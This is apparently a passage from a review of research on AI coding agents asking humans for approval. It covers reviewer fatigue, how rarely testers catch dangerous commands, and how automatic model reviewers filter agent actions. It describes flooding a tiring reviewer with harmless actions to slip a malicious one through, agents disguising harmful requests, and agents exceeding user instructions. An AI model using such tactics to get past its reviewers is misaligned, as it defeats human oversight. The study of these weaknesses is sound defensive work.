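Lei and Huang (2026) used less data in *TACIT-SWITCH*. They ran a cheap model and a strong model once each on every training task. If only the strong model succeeded, an annotator read the cheap model's record and marked the range of steps where a handover looked both useful and early enough to work. From these ranges, the system learned a score that rises as warning signs such as repeated actions build up. The score also accounts for the strong model's chance of succeeding at the task.

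Lei and Huang chose the threshold that solved the most development tasks within a cost budget, then froze it. Their system solved 159 of 274 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 137 when the handover always came at a fixed step, at a similar cost. Handing over a little earlier or later than the marked steps could work just as well.

### Requests that wear out the reviewer

The rules so far treat each request as having a fixed cost. But if answering one request makes a person less careful with the next, an unnecessary request also increases the risk from later ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave most of the actions a risk score, and a simulated reviewer checked those above a threshold. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was

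r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan set the cost of allowing a dangerous action at up to 50 times that of a needless request. With a reviewer who never tired, the cheapest policy was to ask about almost everything. With the tiring reviewer, the safest policy asked less often:

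| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the system asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of being approved. When it asked for approval of only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

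Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledged that the results follow from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. When a language model played three different reviewers, they agreed only moderately about these actions. One rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and another only 45.

### How people answer approval requests

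Anthropic has since measured how well people catch dangerous commands (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

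This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse, but real people started out worse than the simulated reviewer ever became. Testers working on someone else's project may be less careful than programmers protecting their own files. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

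Such low rates greatly change the cost-based threshold. If a reviewer catches a share c of dangerous actions, a request is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds c_a / (c × c_e). With costs of 1 and 20:

| Dangerous actions caught | Ask when risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 17% | 29% |
| 13.6% | 37% |
| 5% | 100% |

At 5%, a request for review is barely worthwhile even when the action is certain to be dangerous. The system would do better to block the action or find a more attentive reviewer.

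Evidence from real projects is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviews came from 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), found no decline in how varied, specific or constructive the remaining comments were.

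People who check an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests that still needed approval. The answers were self-reported, and the survey did not record whether any of the approved actions caused harm.

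The wording of a request can also make it hard to answer well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to requests that didn't show what a command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

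### Fewer requests in coding agents

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for a sample of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user, a request rate of 7.2%. That rate depends on the sandbox's rules and the task, not on how many requests the user is willing to answer.

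Users accept nearly all such requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93%, and the company's later figure is 97%. Most requests are probably for safe actions, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when they have a real choice to make.

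Many users eventually switch approval requests off. In its earlier study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not stopped supervising it. However, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of requests, and only three read them carefully. A switching rule that asks too often can therefore lead users to disable it.

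OpenAI and Anthropic now let another model review most of these actions. In the Codex sample, the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three, so requests to the user fell from 720 to 3. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless.

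Anthropic's version illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and misses. A fast filter first flags suspicious actions, and a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding, then reviews only those:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The dangerous actions were 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to.

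In the experiment with paid testers, a later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so sending them every command it allowed would have added very little protection. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were clicking through requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

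When an action is blocked, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task without asking the user. A false alarm therefore usually requires one more attempt by the agent and takes none of the user's time. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These limits are also hand-picked, and a session can reach 20 blocks either because the agent keeps trying something dangerous or because a long task has produced 20 false alarms.
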